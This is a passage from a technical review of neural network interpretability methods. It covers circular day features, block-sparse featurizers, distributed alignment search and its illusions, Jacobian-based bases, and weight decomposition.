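In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues took the activations at the word for the day and fitted a linear map from their first five principal components to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. Since nothing outside the circle varied, the circle must carry most of the information about the day that the model uses.

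The researchers had fitted this circle using labelled days, but the plane from the SAE clusters worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point on the fitted circle made the model score the new answer an average of 2.58 higher than the original one, compared with 2.01 for the SAE plane. When they applied both at layer 6, the new answer's lead disappeared with the circle fitted at layer 8 but was 2.32 with the SAE plane.

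Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two indices combined. Few others were as clearly interpretable, and Engels and colleagues don't know why. There may be few such features, most may need more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Clustering has to reassemble features that the SAE has broken up. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) follows Bhalla and colleagues in distinguishing two ways SAEs break up features, both known as tiling. In shattering, separate directions cover separate stretches of a curve. In dilution, overlapping sets of directions cover the curve redundantly, and the set changes from point to point. Fel and colleagues argue that an ordinary sparsity penalty leads to tiling because it penalizes every active direction. Representing a three-dimensional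 feature faithfully takes three active directions, while roughly approximating one part of it takes only one.

Their alternative, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), learns the groups from the start and counts active blocks instead of active directions. It assumes that an activation vector has the form

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + noise

with one term for each active feature. Each term is a point on the feature's manifold, a curve or surface such as a circle or sphere, and each manifold lies in a subspace of b dimensions. A circle has only one degree of freedom but spans a plane, so it needs a block of size 2. With the block's directions as the rows of D_g and the feature's b values in z_g, its contribution is z_g D_g.

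To find the active features and their positions, one would minimise

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Fel and colleagues derive this penalty from a simple probabilistic model. Each block is active with probability π, an active feature is equally likely to be anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of volume V, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². An inactive block then contributes a factor of 1 − π to the prior probability and an active one contributes π/V. Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ² gives the price of activating a block:

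λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π)

The penalty is therefore larger for rare features. It is also larger for bigger blocks if V grows with the dimension, so a bigger block has to explain more of the vector to be worth using. The penalty doesn't depend on the position inside the ball or on the axes used to describe that position.

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too hard in general, so the BSF selects them by length. Suppose one block has the values (3, 4) and another has (4.5, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so a BSF that may use only one block keeps the first, although the second contains the largest single value. Fel and colleagues tested three variants:

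- The vanilla BSF calculates its values as xW + c, with a learned matrix W and constants c, and keeps the k longest blocks. Its encoder and decoder are separate.
- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the k longest blocks, but the directions within each are orthonormal. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, multiplied by a single learned number.
- The Group Lasso BSF shortens every block by a learned amount θ and removes those shorter than θ. With θ = 1, for example, (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 and the same direction. Training also penalises the sum of the lengths.

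All three variants treat every rotation of the basis within a block the same way. Only the Grassmannian variant guarantees that the length of z_g is proportional to the length of the feature's contribution to the activation vector, because in the other two a block's directions can have unequal lengths or not be perpendicular. Fel and colleagues train all three with Adam, so the result could still depend on the coordinates used for the activations, as it can for SAEs.

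None of the variants applies ReLU to the values in a block, because the axes inside the block would then matter again. On a circle in a two-dimensional block, a point at 20 degrees has two positive coordinates, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. A point at 110 degrees has a negative first coordinate, so ReLU sets that coordinate to zero and moves the point onto the second axis. If the axes were turned by 90 degrees, ReLU would change the point at 20 degrees instead. ReLU makes the neuron axes special in an MLP's hidden layer in the same way, but that ReLU is part of the network being studied, while a ReLU inside a block would add a preferred basis that comes from the method.

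### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on synthetic data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were lines and half were curved shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each data point was the sum of four features. For each feature, they chose the block whose activity best predicted whether the feature was present and calculated R², the share of the variation in the feature's contribution that this block reproduced. They gave the SAE as many directions per feature as the feature's subspace has dimensions.

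| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Best possible, with the true subspaces known | 0.99 |
| Three BSF variants | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| MFA, with contributions added | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, with signed values and selection by length | 0.85 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

SMixAE and MFA are two other methods that look for multi-dimensional features. SMixAE uses a version of ReLU, and its score rose when Fel and colleagues removed it and selected blocks by length for each data point. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the ReLU.

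MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that each activation vector comes from a single subspace. When several subspaces are plausible, it takes a weighted average of their contributions. If one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), the activation vector is (1, 1), but averaging the two equally gives (0.5, 0.5), and no other weighting gives (1, 1). MFA can therefore learn useful subspaces and still fail to describe inputs with several active features. Adding the subspaces' contributions instead of averaging them raised its R² to 0.88, though this abandons the assumption that each vector comes from a single subspace.

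This test favours BSFs because the researchers generated the data from the model that BSFs assume. It shows that the method can find such features if they exist, but not that real networks contain them.

### Block size in an image model

To choose a block size for real activations, Fel and colleagues looked for the size that needs the fewest bits to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. They estimated this using BSFs trained on the final layer of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. The bit count includes the list of active blocks, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

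Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which ones are active. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of directions must choose 24 of 12,288, which takes about 247 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller error but require more values for each active block, so beyond some size, making them larger is no longer worthwhile.

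At an accuracy of R² = 0.8, the Grassmannian BSF had the shortest descriptions with blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions. At this accuracy, DINOv3's activations were still good enough for classifying images and outlining objects, but estimating depth required about 0.9. The best block size decreased as the number of blocks grew. For the vanilla variant, the best size was between 1 and 3, where a block of size 1 is an SAE direction that can take negative values. Fel and colleagues note that the minima were shallow, and they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. They also kept the number of blocks fixed as the block size varied, so the SAE at one end of each curve has fewer directions than the BSFs it is compared with.

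In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun then gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. The stable rank, usually defined as a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction, levelled off at around 3. They conclude that most concepts in the vision models are multi-dimensional, and suggest that this is unsurprising in images of a three-dimensional world.

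The figure of three is the stable rank. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was around 10 for blocks of 16 dimensions in the vanilla and Grassmannian variants. For example, if one direction in a block has a variance of 1 and the other fifteen have about 0.13 each, the stable rank is about 3 and the effective rank is about 11. Neither rank measures how much the weak directions affect what the network does.

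### Reading a block

A block's length measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position shows which version of the feature is present. To test what the length measures, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects while moving an artificial sun around them. The length of one block followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both blocks responded to all twelve objects.

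Reading the position requires axes, and the axes the BSF learned are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to the block's contributions and display the first three components as red, green and blue. In one block for arches, the bottom and top of an arch appeared in different colours.

PCA makes the reading reproducible, but it doesn't find a basis that the network uses. The components depend on which images the researchers include. On an evenly covered circle, every direction has the same variance, so PCA has no unique solution. This is harmless for a circle, but if a block contains two separate features, PCA may mix them, as in the earlier example with A and B.

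Fel and colleagues also changed positions within blocks while the image generator SDXL generated images. Holding the pretzel block at different points changed the pretzels' shape, and moving within a hat block changed the brim and crown. The researchers showed these effects in pictures but didn't report a score comparing them with the effects of moving along SAE directions.

### One curve or many detectors

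The curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier, are a well-known example of neurons that line up with interpretable features. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons in the model's early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. In 2024, Gorton found SAE features for orientations that these neurons did not cover. Together, the neurons and SAE features appear to form a long list of separate detectors.

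Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of 16 dimensions and found one that was active for curves of every orientation. As they turned a synthetic curve through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Apart from its average, such a loop is a sum of simple waves:

m(θ) = a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ + a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ + …

where θ is the orientation and each pair of vectors, such as a₁ and b₁, spans a plane. The first wave, which repeats every 360 degrees, accounted for 59% of the variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounted for 18%, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounted for 12%. Any loop can be written as a sum of waves, so the researchers also passed in an artificial signal made of the first wave and noise. The second and third waves then accounted for only 0.04% each, which means that the larger shares come from the network.

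These extra waves help explain how narrow detectors can arise. A neuron that reads only the first wave responds in proportion to cos(θ − φ), where φ is its preferred orientation, and its response falls to half its peak 60 degrees from φ. If it reads the first three waves in equal amounts, its response falls to half within 30 degrees. Olah had suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a network might bend a manifold into extra dimensions in this way to tell nearby points apart, and warned against dismissing the later principal components as noise. The second wave also fits an older observation that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

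Fel and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAE features both give a fragmented view of one continuous feature, and that the large number of SAE features is an artefact of the method. This is convincing for the SAE, because its sparsity penalty favours splitting a continuous feature into many local pieces. Neurons are different because the network itself applies a ReLU to each one. A circle needs coordinates that can be negative, but a neuron's output after a ReLU can't be, so a layer has to spread the circle over several neurons that each cover part of it. The division into detectors is therefore part of how the network computes, although the exact number of detectors and their preferred orientations may be arbitrary.

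An interpretable neuron may therefore represent only part of a feature. A rotation test might well find that the curve neurons differ from random mixtures of them, since each neuron covers a narrow range of orientations and a random mixture would not. But this would show that the neurons align with pieces of the feature, while the subspace represents orientation as a whole.

The block also doesn't show that the neurons get their values from a shared circle. Its directions are weighted sums of neurons, so it describes how the neurons vary together. Fel and colleagues call this analysis, like all the others before their SDXL experiments, purely statistical. Later layers might use the orientation as a continuous quantity or use individual detectors.

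### Features that split across blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that a BSF often doesn't give each feature its own block. If it always did, only the harmless freedom inside each block would remain. They trained Grassmannian BSFs on similar synthetic data, with 256 three-dimensional blocks for 128 features. These settings should suit the method, because no feature needs more than three dimensions and the number of active blocks matched the number of active features.

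The BSF's average R² was 0.77. This is lower than in the original tests, but the two figures are hard to compare because the setups differed. For example, Jerpelea and Ananthram left out the learned scale. An SAE with the same number of parameters reached 0.36 with single directions, and up to 0.65 when they grouped its directions afterwards. When they made some features occur together, the BSF stayed at 0.77 and the best grouped SAE fell to 0.59, so the advantage of using blocks grew.

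Jerpelea and Ananthram then trained ten BSFs on the same data from different random seeds. Lines, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had a block of their own. Other shapes had one block in some runs and two in others, and sometimes eight blocks were not enough to reach an R² of 0.8. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so a block can represent each of these shapes, and the failures came from training.

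Changing the number of blocks in either direction didn't reduce feature splitting, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made it worse, with every feature split. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that shared a feature and found that both blocks began to specialise in it at about the same time. At first their subspaces overlapped about twice as much as random ones, but later they became nearly perpendicular and each covered a different part of the feature's subspace. The researchers suspect that each block learns mainly from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces small differences between the two, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

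Splitting a feature across blocks brings back an arbitrary choice that blocks were supposed to remove. If two blocks divide a three-dimensional feature into a plane and a line, the feature's shape may not favour any particular division, and the result can depend on the random seed. This choice is unrelated to the neuron axes. The method can freely rotate the basis inside each block, but the boundary between the blocks still depends on a direction that the data may not determine.

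Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the BSF selects blocks:

1. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and accepts each one unless its subspace overlaps too much with that of a block it has already accepted.
2. Whenever it rejects a block for this reason, it records a win for the accepted one.
3. If the overlap between two blocks later passes a higher threshold, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever both compete.

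Two overlapping blocks can no longer split a feature between them on the same input, so each has to learn the whole feature, which makes them similar enough for the final decision. On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90. These results come from synthetic data, where the researchers knew the right answer and could tune the thresholds to match it. They report that most features in DINOv3 and in CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, were still split over several blocks, and that they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

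### Blocks of the wrong size

A block can also be too large. Jerpelea and Ananthram found cases where one three-dimensional block held three separate lines. This is another reason to doubt the estimate of three dimensions per concept in DINOv3, because a stable rank of three could come from one three-dimensional feature or from three one-dimensional features that share a block. When they trained one set of blocks on synthetic activations from two models at once, a block often combined a feature found only in the first model with an unrelated one found only in the second.

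The obvious solution is to use blocks of several sizes. The researchers tried 128 blocks with one dimension, 38 with two and 90 with three. When they selected blocks by length, the larger ones were selected too often, because a vector with more coordinates tends to be longer. When they corrected for this by dividing each length by the square root of the block's size, the smallest blocks were selected too often. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension also failed, as did replacing the fixed number of active blocks with a learned threshold.

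A dictionary with the right mixture of block sizes would have had a lower loss than one with equal blocks, but training didn't find it. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it. For now, someone has to choose a single block size before training, and that choice influences which directions share a block.

*Guided Group Featurizers* uses labels to decide what belongs in a block. Chang and Krutsylo used photographs from existing datasets whose labels mark where each object is. They set the initial directions of some blocks from the marked regions and rewarded blocks during training for capturing one kind of object. They then had AI models compare pairs of the image regions that most activate a block. The models judged that the two regions shared a specific meaning 93.4% of the time, compared to 67.9% for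 a vanilla BSF trained with the same object labels but without the label-based initial directions and adjustable weights. For kinds of object whose labels were withheld, a single block detected 66.1% of the image sections that contained the object, compared to 59.2% for the vanilla BSF, with about 5% false alarms in both cases.

Guidance therefore seems to help even beyond the labelled categories. But it makes the blocks depend on what people chose to label, and a network may divide images differently. Labels also can't guide a search for features that nobody has thought of.

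### Blocks in language models

Most of the evidence for BSFs comes from images. Fel and colleagues suspect that BSFs would fit language poorly if applied directly, because text features may have temporal or hierarchical structure that a sum of independent blocks doesn't capture. SMixAE and MFA were both designed for language models, but the scores in the table come from the synthetic test.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes another block method, which Fel and colleagues describe as a theoretical treatment for language models. It also keeps the longest blocks, but adds a penalty on the size of each:

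λ × (sum of the singular values of D_k E_k)

where E_k is the block's encoder and D_k its decoder. The singular values measure how strongly the block passes on activations along each of its dimensions, so the penalty encourages a block to leave unnecessary dimensions unused. It depends only on the product of the two matrices, and changing the basis inside the block doesn't affect that product. In principle, blocks could then start out equal in size and shrink to fit their features, which might avoid the competition between sizes that defeated Jerpelea and Ananthram.

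### One feature or many

Even a circle that fits perfectly into one block can be described without blocks. Olah discussed this in 2024, in response to an earlier version of the work by Engels and colleagues. Every point on a manifold defines a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. Each ray therefore behaves like a one-dimensional feature, and one can regard a multi-dimensional feature as an infinite collection of them, though none is privileged over the others.

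Seven directions, one for each day of the week and only one active at a time, can exactly reproduce seven points on a circle. This description omits that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. For a continuous circle of radius 1, twelve evenly spaced directions with one active at a time leave a squared error of up to 0.067, and 36 directions reduce it to 0.008. Adding more directions can make the error as small as one likes, so accuracy alone isn't enough to establish that the circle is a single feature.

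Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this is some evidence that the days form a single feature. Engels and colleagues tried something similar in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early versions moved towards the previous day on the circle and the late versions towards the next. There is no particular reason to expect this from seven independent features, though a model could also produce the intermediate points by partly activating two neighbouring days.

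They also moved the activation to points throughout the plane, inside and outside the circle, and recorded which day Mistral gave as its answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle, and they conclude that the model treats the circle as one multi-dimensional representation. But if later layers compared the point with seven fixed directions and chose the best match, the plane would also divide into seven wedges by angle. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining what the later layers do with the plane.

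## Choosing subspaces by their role in the network's computation

PCA, ICA, NDM, SAEs and BSFs all choose their directions or subspaces from activations alone. If two networks compute the same activations up to some layer and differ only in later layers, these methods return the same directions or subspaces for both at that layer. Methods can take the later computation into account by changing activations and recording the effect on the output, calculating how strongly each layer responds to the one before it, or decomposing the weights.

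### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose that a layer represents four animals in three dimensions, which stand for size, furriness and tail length.

| Animal | Size | Furriness | Tail length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Hippo | 0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Hamster | −0.58 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Lizard | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.58 |

Each animal's vector has length 1, and the dot product between any two is −1/3. So if only one animal is present, taking the dot product with each animal's vector and applying ReLU gives 1 for that animal and 0 for the others. One circuit in the next layer stores a fact about hippos and reads along the hippo direction. Another circuit reads the size of animals, as well as of houses and economies.

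We can describe the hippo's activation vector with a dictionary of animals, as one active animal, or with a dictionary of attributes, as three active attributes. Either dictionary makes one circuit look simple and the other complicated. With the animal dictionary, the hippo circuit has one connection and the size circuit has four. With the attribute dictionary, the size circuit has one connection and the hippo circuit has three. If there were a thousand animals and fifty attributes in a fifty-dimensional space, the size circuit would have a thousand connections to animals, and the hippo circuit would have fifty to attributes.

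Putting both sets of directions in one dictionary doesn't help, because each set already accounts for the whole vector, so together they add up to twice the vector. Halving all the values would correct the sum, but the values would no longer match what the circuits read. The hippo circuit would get half its input from the hippo entry and the other half from the three attributes.

An SAE's sparsity penalty favours the animals, because the hippo's values then add up to 1 instead of 1.73. The penalty would still favour them if the hippo circuit didn't exist and the next layer read only attributes. A subspace search could return the whole three-dimensional space, which avoids a wrong choice but doesn't show what either circuit reads.

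One of this network's circuits responds to the particular combination of large, bald and short-tailed, which is how the network represents a hippo. A list of attributes makes this circuit hard to recognise for the same reason that a list of neurons would. This is a problem even if the attributes are the real units. It could be argued that they are, and that the network represents nothing about a hippo beyond these three attributes, since it cannot represent a hippo with arbitrary other attributes.

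If the network learns a new attribute during fine-tuning, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name, new circuits may read a hippo direction that includes it while old circuits keep reading the original direction. Labelling both directions "hippo" would hide the difference. However, feature directions can shift during fine-tuning in any network, so this is a reason to record exactly what each circuit reads rather than an argument against animal features.

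The problem would be smaller if each animal also had its own label direction, perpendicular to all the attributes, because a dictionary of labels and attributes could then describe every vector. The problem would probably return if the labels accounted for only part of what the animal circuits read. The example shows that activations don't always determine which set of directions to choose, but it doesn't show how often circuits in real networks read the same activations along different sets of directions.

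### Distributed alignment search

Huang and Hahn used patching to evaluate subspaces that they had already found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, made a similar intervention the criterion for choosing the subspace. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow, with at least one intermediate variable. If the task is to decide whether the statements w = x and y = z are both true or both false, the variable could be whether w = x.
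2. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k. DAS starts with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. The network processes two inputs, a base and a source, and DAS multiplies both activation vectors by R.
4. DAS replaces the first k coordinates of the base's rotated vector with the source's, and multiplies by Rᵀ to return to the original coordinates. The network then completes its computation.
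5. The algorithm supplies the correct answer, which is its output for the base input when its variable has the source's value.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's output and this answer over many pairs of inputs.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "p and q". The network has two neurons and outputs "true" if their activations sum to more than 1.8. Its weights rotate the input (p, q) by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). If we copy the first neuron's activation from the second input to the first, we get (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54. The network outputs "false", although p and q should now both be true. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees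 too, the coordinates are p and q. Copying the p coordinate gives (0.60, 1.28) in the original coordinates, and the network outputs "true". A search restricted to individual neurons would therefore miss p, even though the network represents it.

The intervention also shows what DAS makes independent of the basis. If the chosen directions form the rows of a matrix U, the new activation vector is

h′ = h_base + UᵀU(h_source − h_base)

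Rotating the directions within the subspace doesn't change UᵀU, so h′ and the loss stay the same, and DAS therefore has the within-block rotation freedom. If we rotate the whole layer and adjust the weights after it to compensate, the correspondingly rotated subspace has the same loss, so the DAS objective is also rotation-equivariant.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) still depends on the researcher's hypothesis, and it can't find a variable that nobody has proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether interpretability methods have unique answers, describes DAS as a "what-then-where" method because researchers propose an algorithm first and then search for where the network implements it. Choosing a different variable changes the loss and possibly the subspace that DAS finds.

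The number of dimensions, k, is another choice. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which replaces the manual search for k with a learned mask that gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. If two coordinates have different weights, rotating them into each other changes the intervention. The choice of basis within the subspace is therefore completely free only when all the weights inside it are equal.

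A perfect score doesn't show that the network computes the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the equality task and found subspaces for w = x and y = z with 100% accuracy. They also reached 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, using a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could divide the representation of word implication into separate representations of the two words, so the subspace represented the words rather than the relation between them. The representations of equality did not divide in this way, which is better evidence that the network had computed the relation.

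### Patching through a dormant pathway

Changing a subspace can even produce the predicted answer when the network doesn't use that subspace for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the patched direction combines two others:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output.
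- A dormant direction can change the output but has the same value for both inputs.

A small example is an MLP with two hidden neurons. Its output is the value of the second neuron, and a positive output favours the answer "Paris". The hidden vector is (1, 0) for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for one about the Colosseum. The MLP outputs 0 in both cases, so the answer must come from elsewhere in the model.

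Now we patch the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. The activation's dot product with this direction is 0.71 for the Eiffel Tower and −0.71 for the Colosseum, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the MLP's output rises to 1.

| What we copy into the Colosseum prompt | New hidden vector | MLP output |
|---|---|---|
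| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 0), disconnected | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0, 1), dormant | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole plane | (1, 0) | 0 |

Patching this direction seems to locate the fact about Paris in the MLP, but replacing the entire hidden vector has no effect. DAS would favour the misleading direction because its loss depends only on the output. It is therefore useful to check whether the effect remains when patching a larger subspace that contains the original one.

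Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer when they applied DAS to the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The direction seemed to carry the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers between two components that exchange the relevant information. The MLP's second matrix maps the hidden layer to a stream vector that is typically a quarter as long, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the layer's output.

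In the same task, they also found a direction that did carry the position, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They don't conclude that patching subspaces is useless, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than MLP hidden layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to the way that group had trained and evaluated DAS.

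The small example shows why the definition is open to dispute. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first lies along the patched direction (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (0.71, −0.71), the Eiffel Tower vector becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the Colosseum vector (−0.71, −0.71). Both new coordinates carry the landmark. The first raises the output and the second lowers it by the same amount, so patching only the first changes the output. We can therefore describe the same layer as having a disconnected and a dormant direction, or as having two active pathways that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent, but consider it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pathways that happen to cancel exactly.

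The activation function could help decide between these descriptions. Cancellation is a natural description if the two pathways correspond to actual neurons, because the network has then computed them separately, but it is less convincing if they are arbitrary mixtures of thousands of neurons. The output matrix can't settle this because it is equally consistent with both descriptions.

### What happens without the restriction to rotations

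DAS assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace, which a rotation can separate from the rest of the space. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, allows any invertible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that allowing any such map makes the test trivial, because under their assumptions one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task.

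The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, and that every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activation vector, calculate the algorithm's variable and place it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can select a vector that makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

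The experiments compared three kinds of map. The identity map selects groups of neurons, so using it means assuming that variables align with the neuron basis. The second was an orthogonal map, as in ordinary DAS, and the third was an invertible neural network, which is nonlinear. On the equality task, orthogonal maps found the variables less reliably in the third layer of a small network, while nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. With a nonlinear map, accuracy exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. The theorem does not cover this last result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

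Sutter and colleagues also used Pythia, a family of language models, to test an algorithm for identifying which of two people receives something. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of orthogonal maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

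Intuitively, this favours orthogonal maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the intuition formally. Without an assumption about how networks encode information, they see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. Testing the map on new inputs helps somewhat. When they trained and tested the nonlinear map on different names, it no longer worked well. But nonlinear maps did generalise in other experiments, so good performance on new inputs isn't enough to show that the network follows the algorithm.

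The theorem doesn't make ordinary DAS trivial, since the proof needs maps far more flexible than rotations. It does show that a DAS result is evidence partly because the search is restricted to rotations. Searching over all rotations avoids a choice of axes, but extending the search to all invertible maps would make the test uninformative.

### Rotating until layers interact sparsely

Another approach needs no hypothesis about the algorithm. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate of one layer on each coordinate of the next. If the coordinates correspond to the parts of the computation, each should affect only a few others, and most entries should be zero. One can therefore rotate both layers to make the matrix as sparse as possible:

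J becomes SJRᵀ

where R rotates the earlier layer and S the later one.

This criterion is too easy to satisfy with a single input, because suitable rotations R and S can make any matrix diagonal, as in Bird's simplification of isotropic networks. So the same rotations have to work for many inputs, whose Jacobians differ because the activation function responds differently to each.

The earlier features A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (−0.8, 0.6) show how several inputs can determine the axes. Suppose that the next layer computes ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), where a and b are the values of A and B. There are three cases in which at least one value is positive:

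| Input | First row of J | Second row of J |
|---|---|---|
| a and b positive | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Only a positive | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Only b positive | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

In the first case, J is a rotation, so for every choice of R there is an S that turns J into the identity matrix, and this input doesn't single out any axes. In the second case, J has a single nonzero entry only if one axis of the earlier layer runs along A, and in the third only if one runs along B. The method thus finds A and B although neither lies on a neuron axis in the earlier layer. It can do this because the ReLU in the later layer allows permutations and rescaling of its neurons but no other change of basis.

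This still chooses a basis, but by a different criterion, the sparsity of interactions. The criterion may not give a consistent answer, because a middle layer is the output of one step and the input of the next, and the best axes for the two steps may differ. If they agreed without being forced to, that would be evidence that the basis matters to the network's computation. One can also start from a layer whose coordinates already have a clear meaning, such as the pixels of an image, and work forwards, but then any mistake in one layer affects the next.

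The Local Interaction Basis, a method from 2024, drops directions that are irrelevant to the computation and aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. It scales each direction by its importance for later layers and does not search for sparse entries. In networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10, the resulting features interacted more sparsely than principal components did. But in language models, the method did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability.

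A basis also has too few directions for the animal example, because in three dimensions it can include size, furriness and tail length, but not the hippo direction as well.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts instead of dividing the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

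W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has rank one, so it reads a single direction v and writes a single direction u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component by the direction it reads, the direction it writes, and a rule for when it matters. The method can handle superposition because it allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. An earlier version needed a full copy of the network's weights for every component, which took a lot of computing resources.

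In the animal example, one subcomponent can read the hippo direction and another can read size. Their directions overlap, but nothing is counted twice, because the two subcomponents add up to the weights and don't have to add up to the activation vector, so the two circuits no longer have to share a dictionary.

But a matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one terms in infinitely many ways, so the method still needs a criterion. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, choose the terms by when the network needs them. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works as follows:

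1. It represents each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, plus a remainder that training keeps small.
2. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, from 0 to 1.
3. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be reduced by any amount.
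4. Training penalises any resulting change in the language model's predictions. VPD draws some of the multipliers at random and chooses others adversarially, to cause the largest possible change.
5. Further penalties encourage low importance and discourage subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

VPD requires the model to work when any of the unimportant subcomponents are partly or fully present, as well as when all of them are absent. This guards against the splitting that affects SAEs. Suppose a mechanism copies points on a circle, and a decomposition represents it with twelve subcomponents, each of which reads and writes one of twelve evenly spaced directions. For a point along one of these directions, the subcomponent for that direction gives the right output on its own. If the other eleven are switched on too, the output is six times as large as it should be. The requirement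 therefore favors using two subcomponents for the plane instead of twelve.

Those two subcomponents bring back the freedom to rotate within a block, because applying the same rotation to the pair of read directions and the pair of write directions doesn't change the sum of the subcomponents. Their importance doesn't determine the axes inside the plane if the network always needs both, but the penalty on importance can favour particular axes if some inputs need only one, just as the inputs with one active ReLU did for the Jacobian. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way to group subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable individually.

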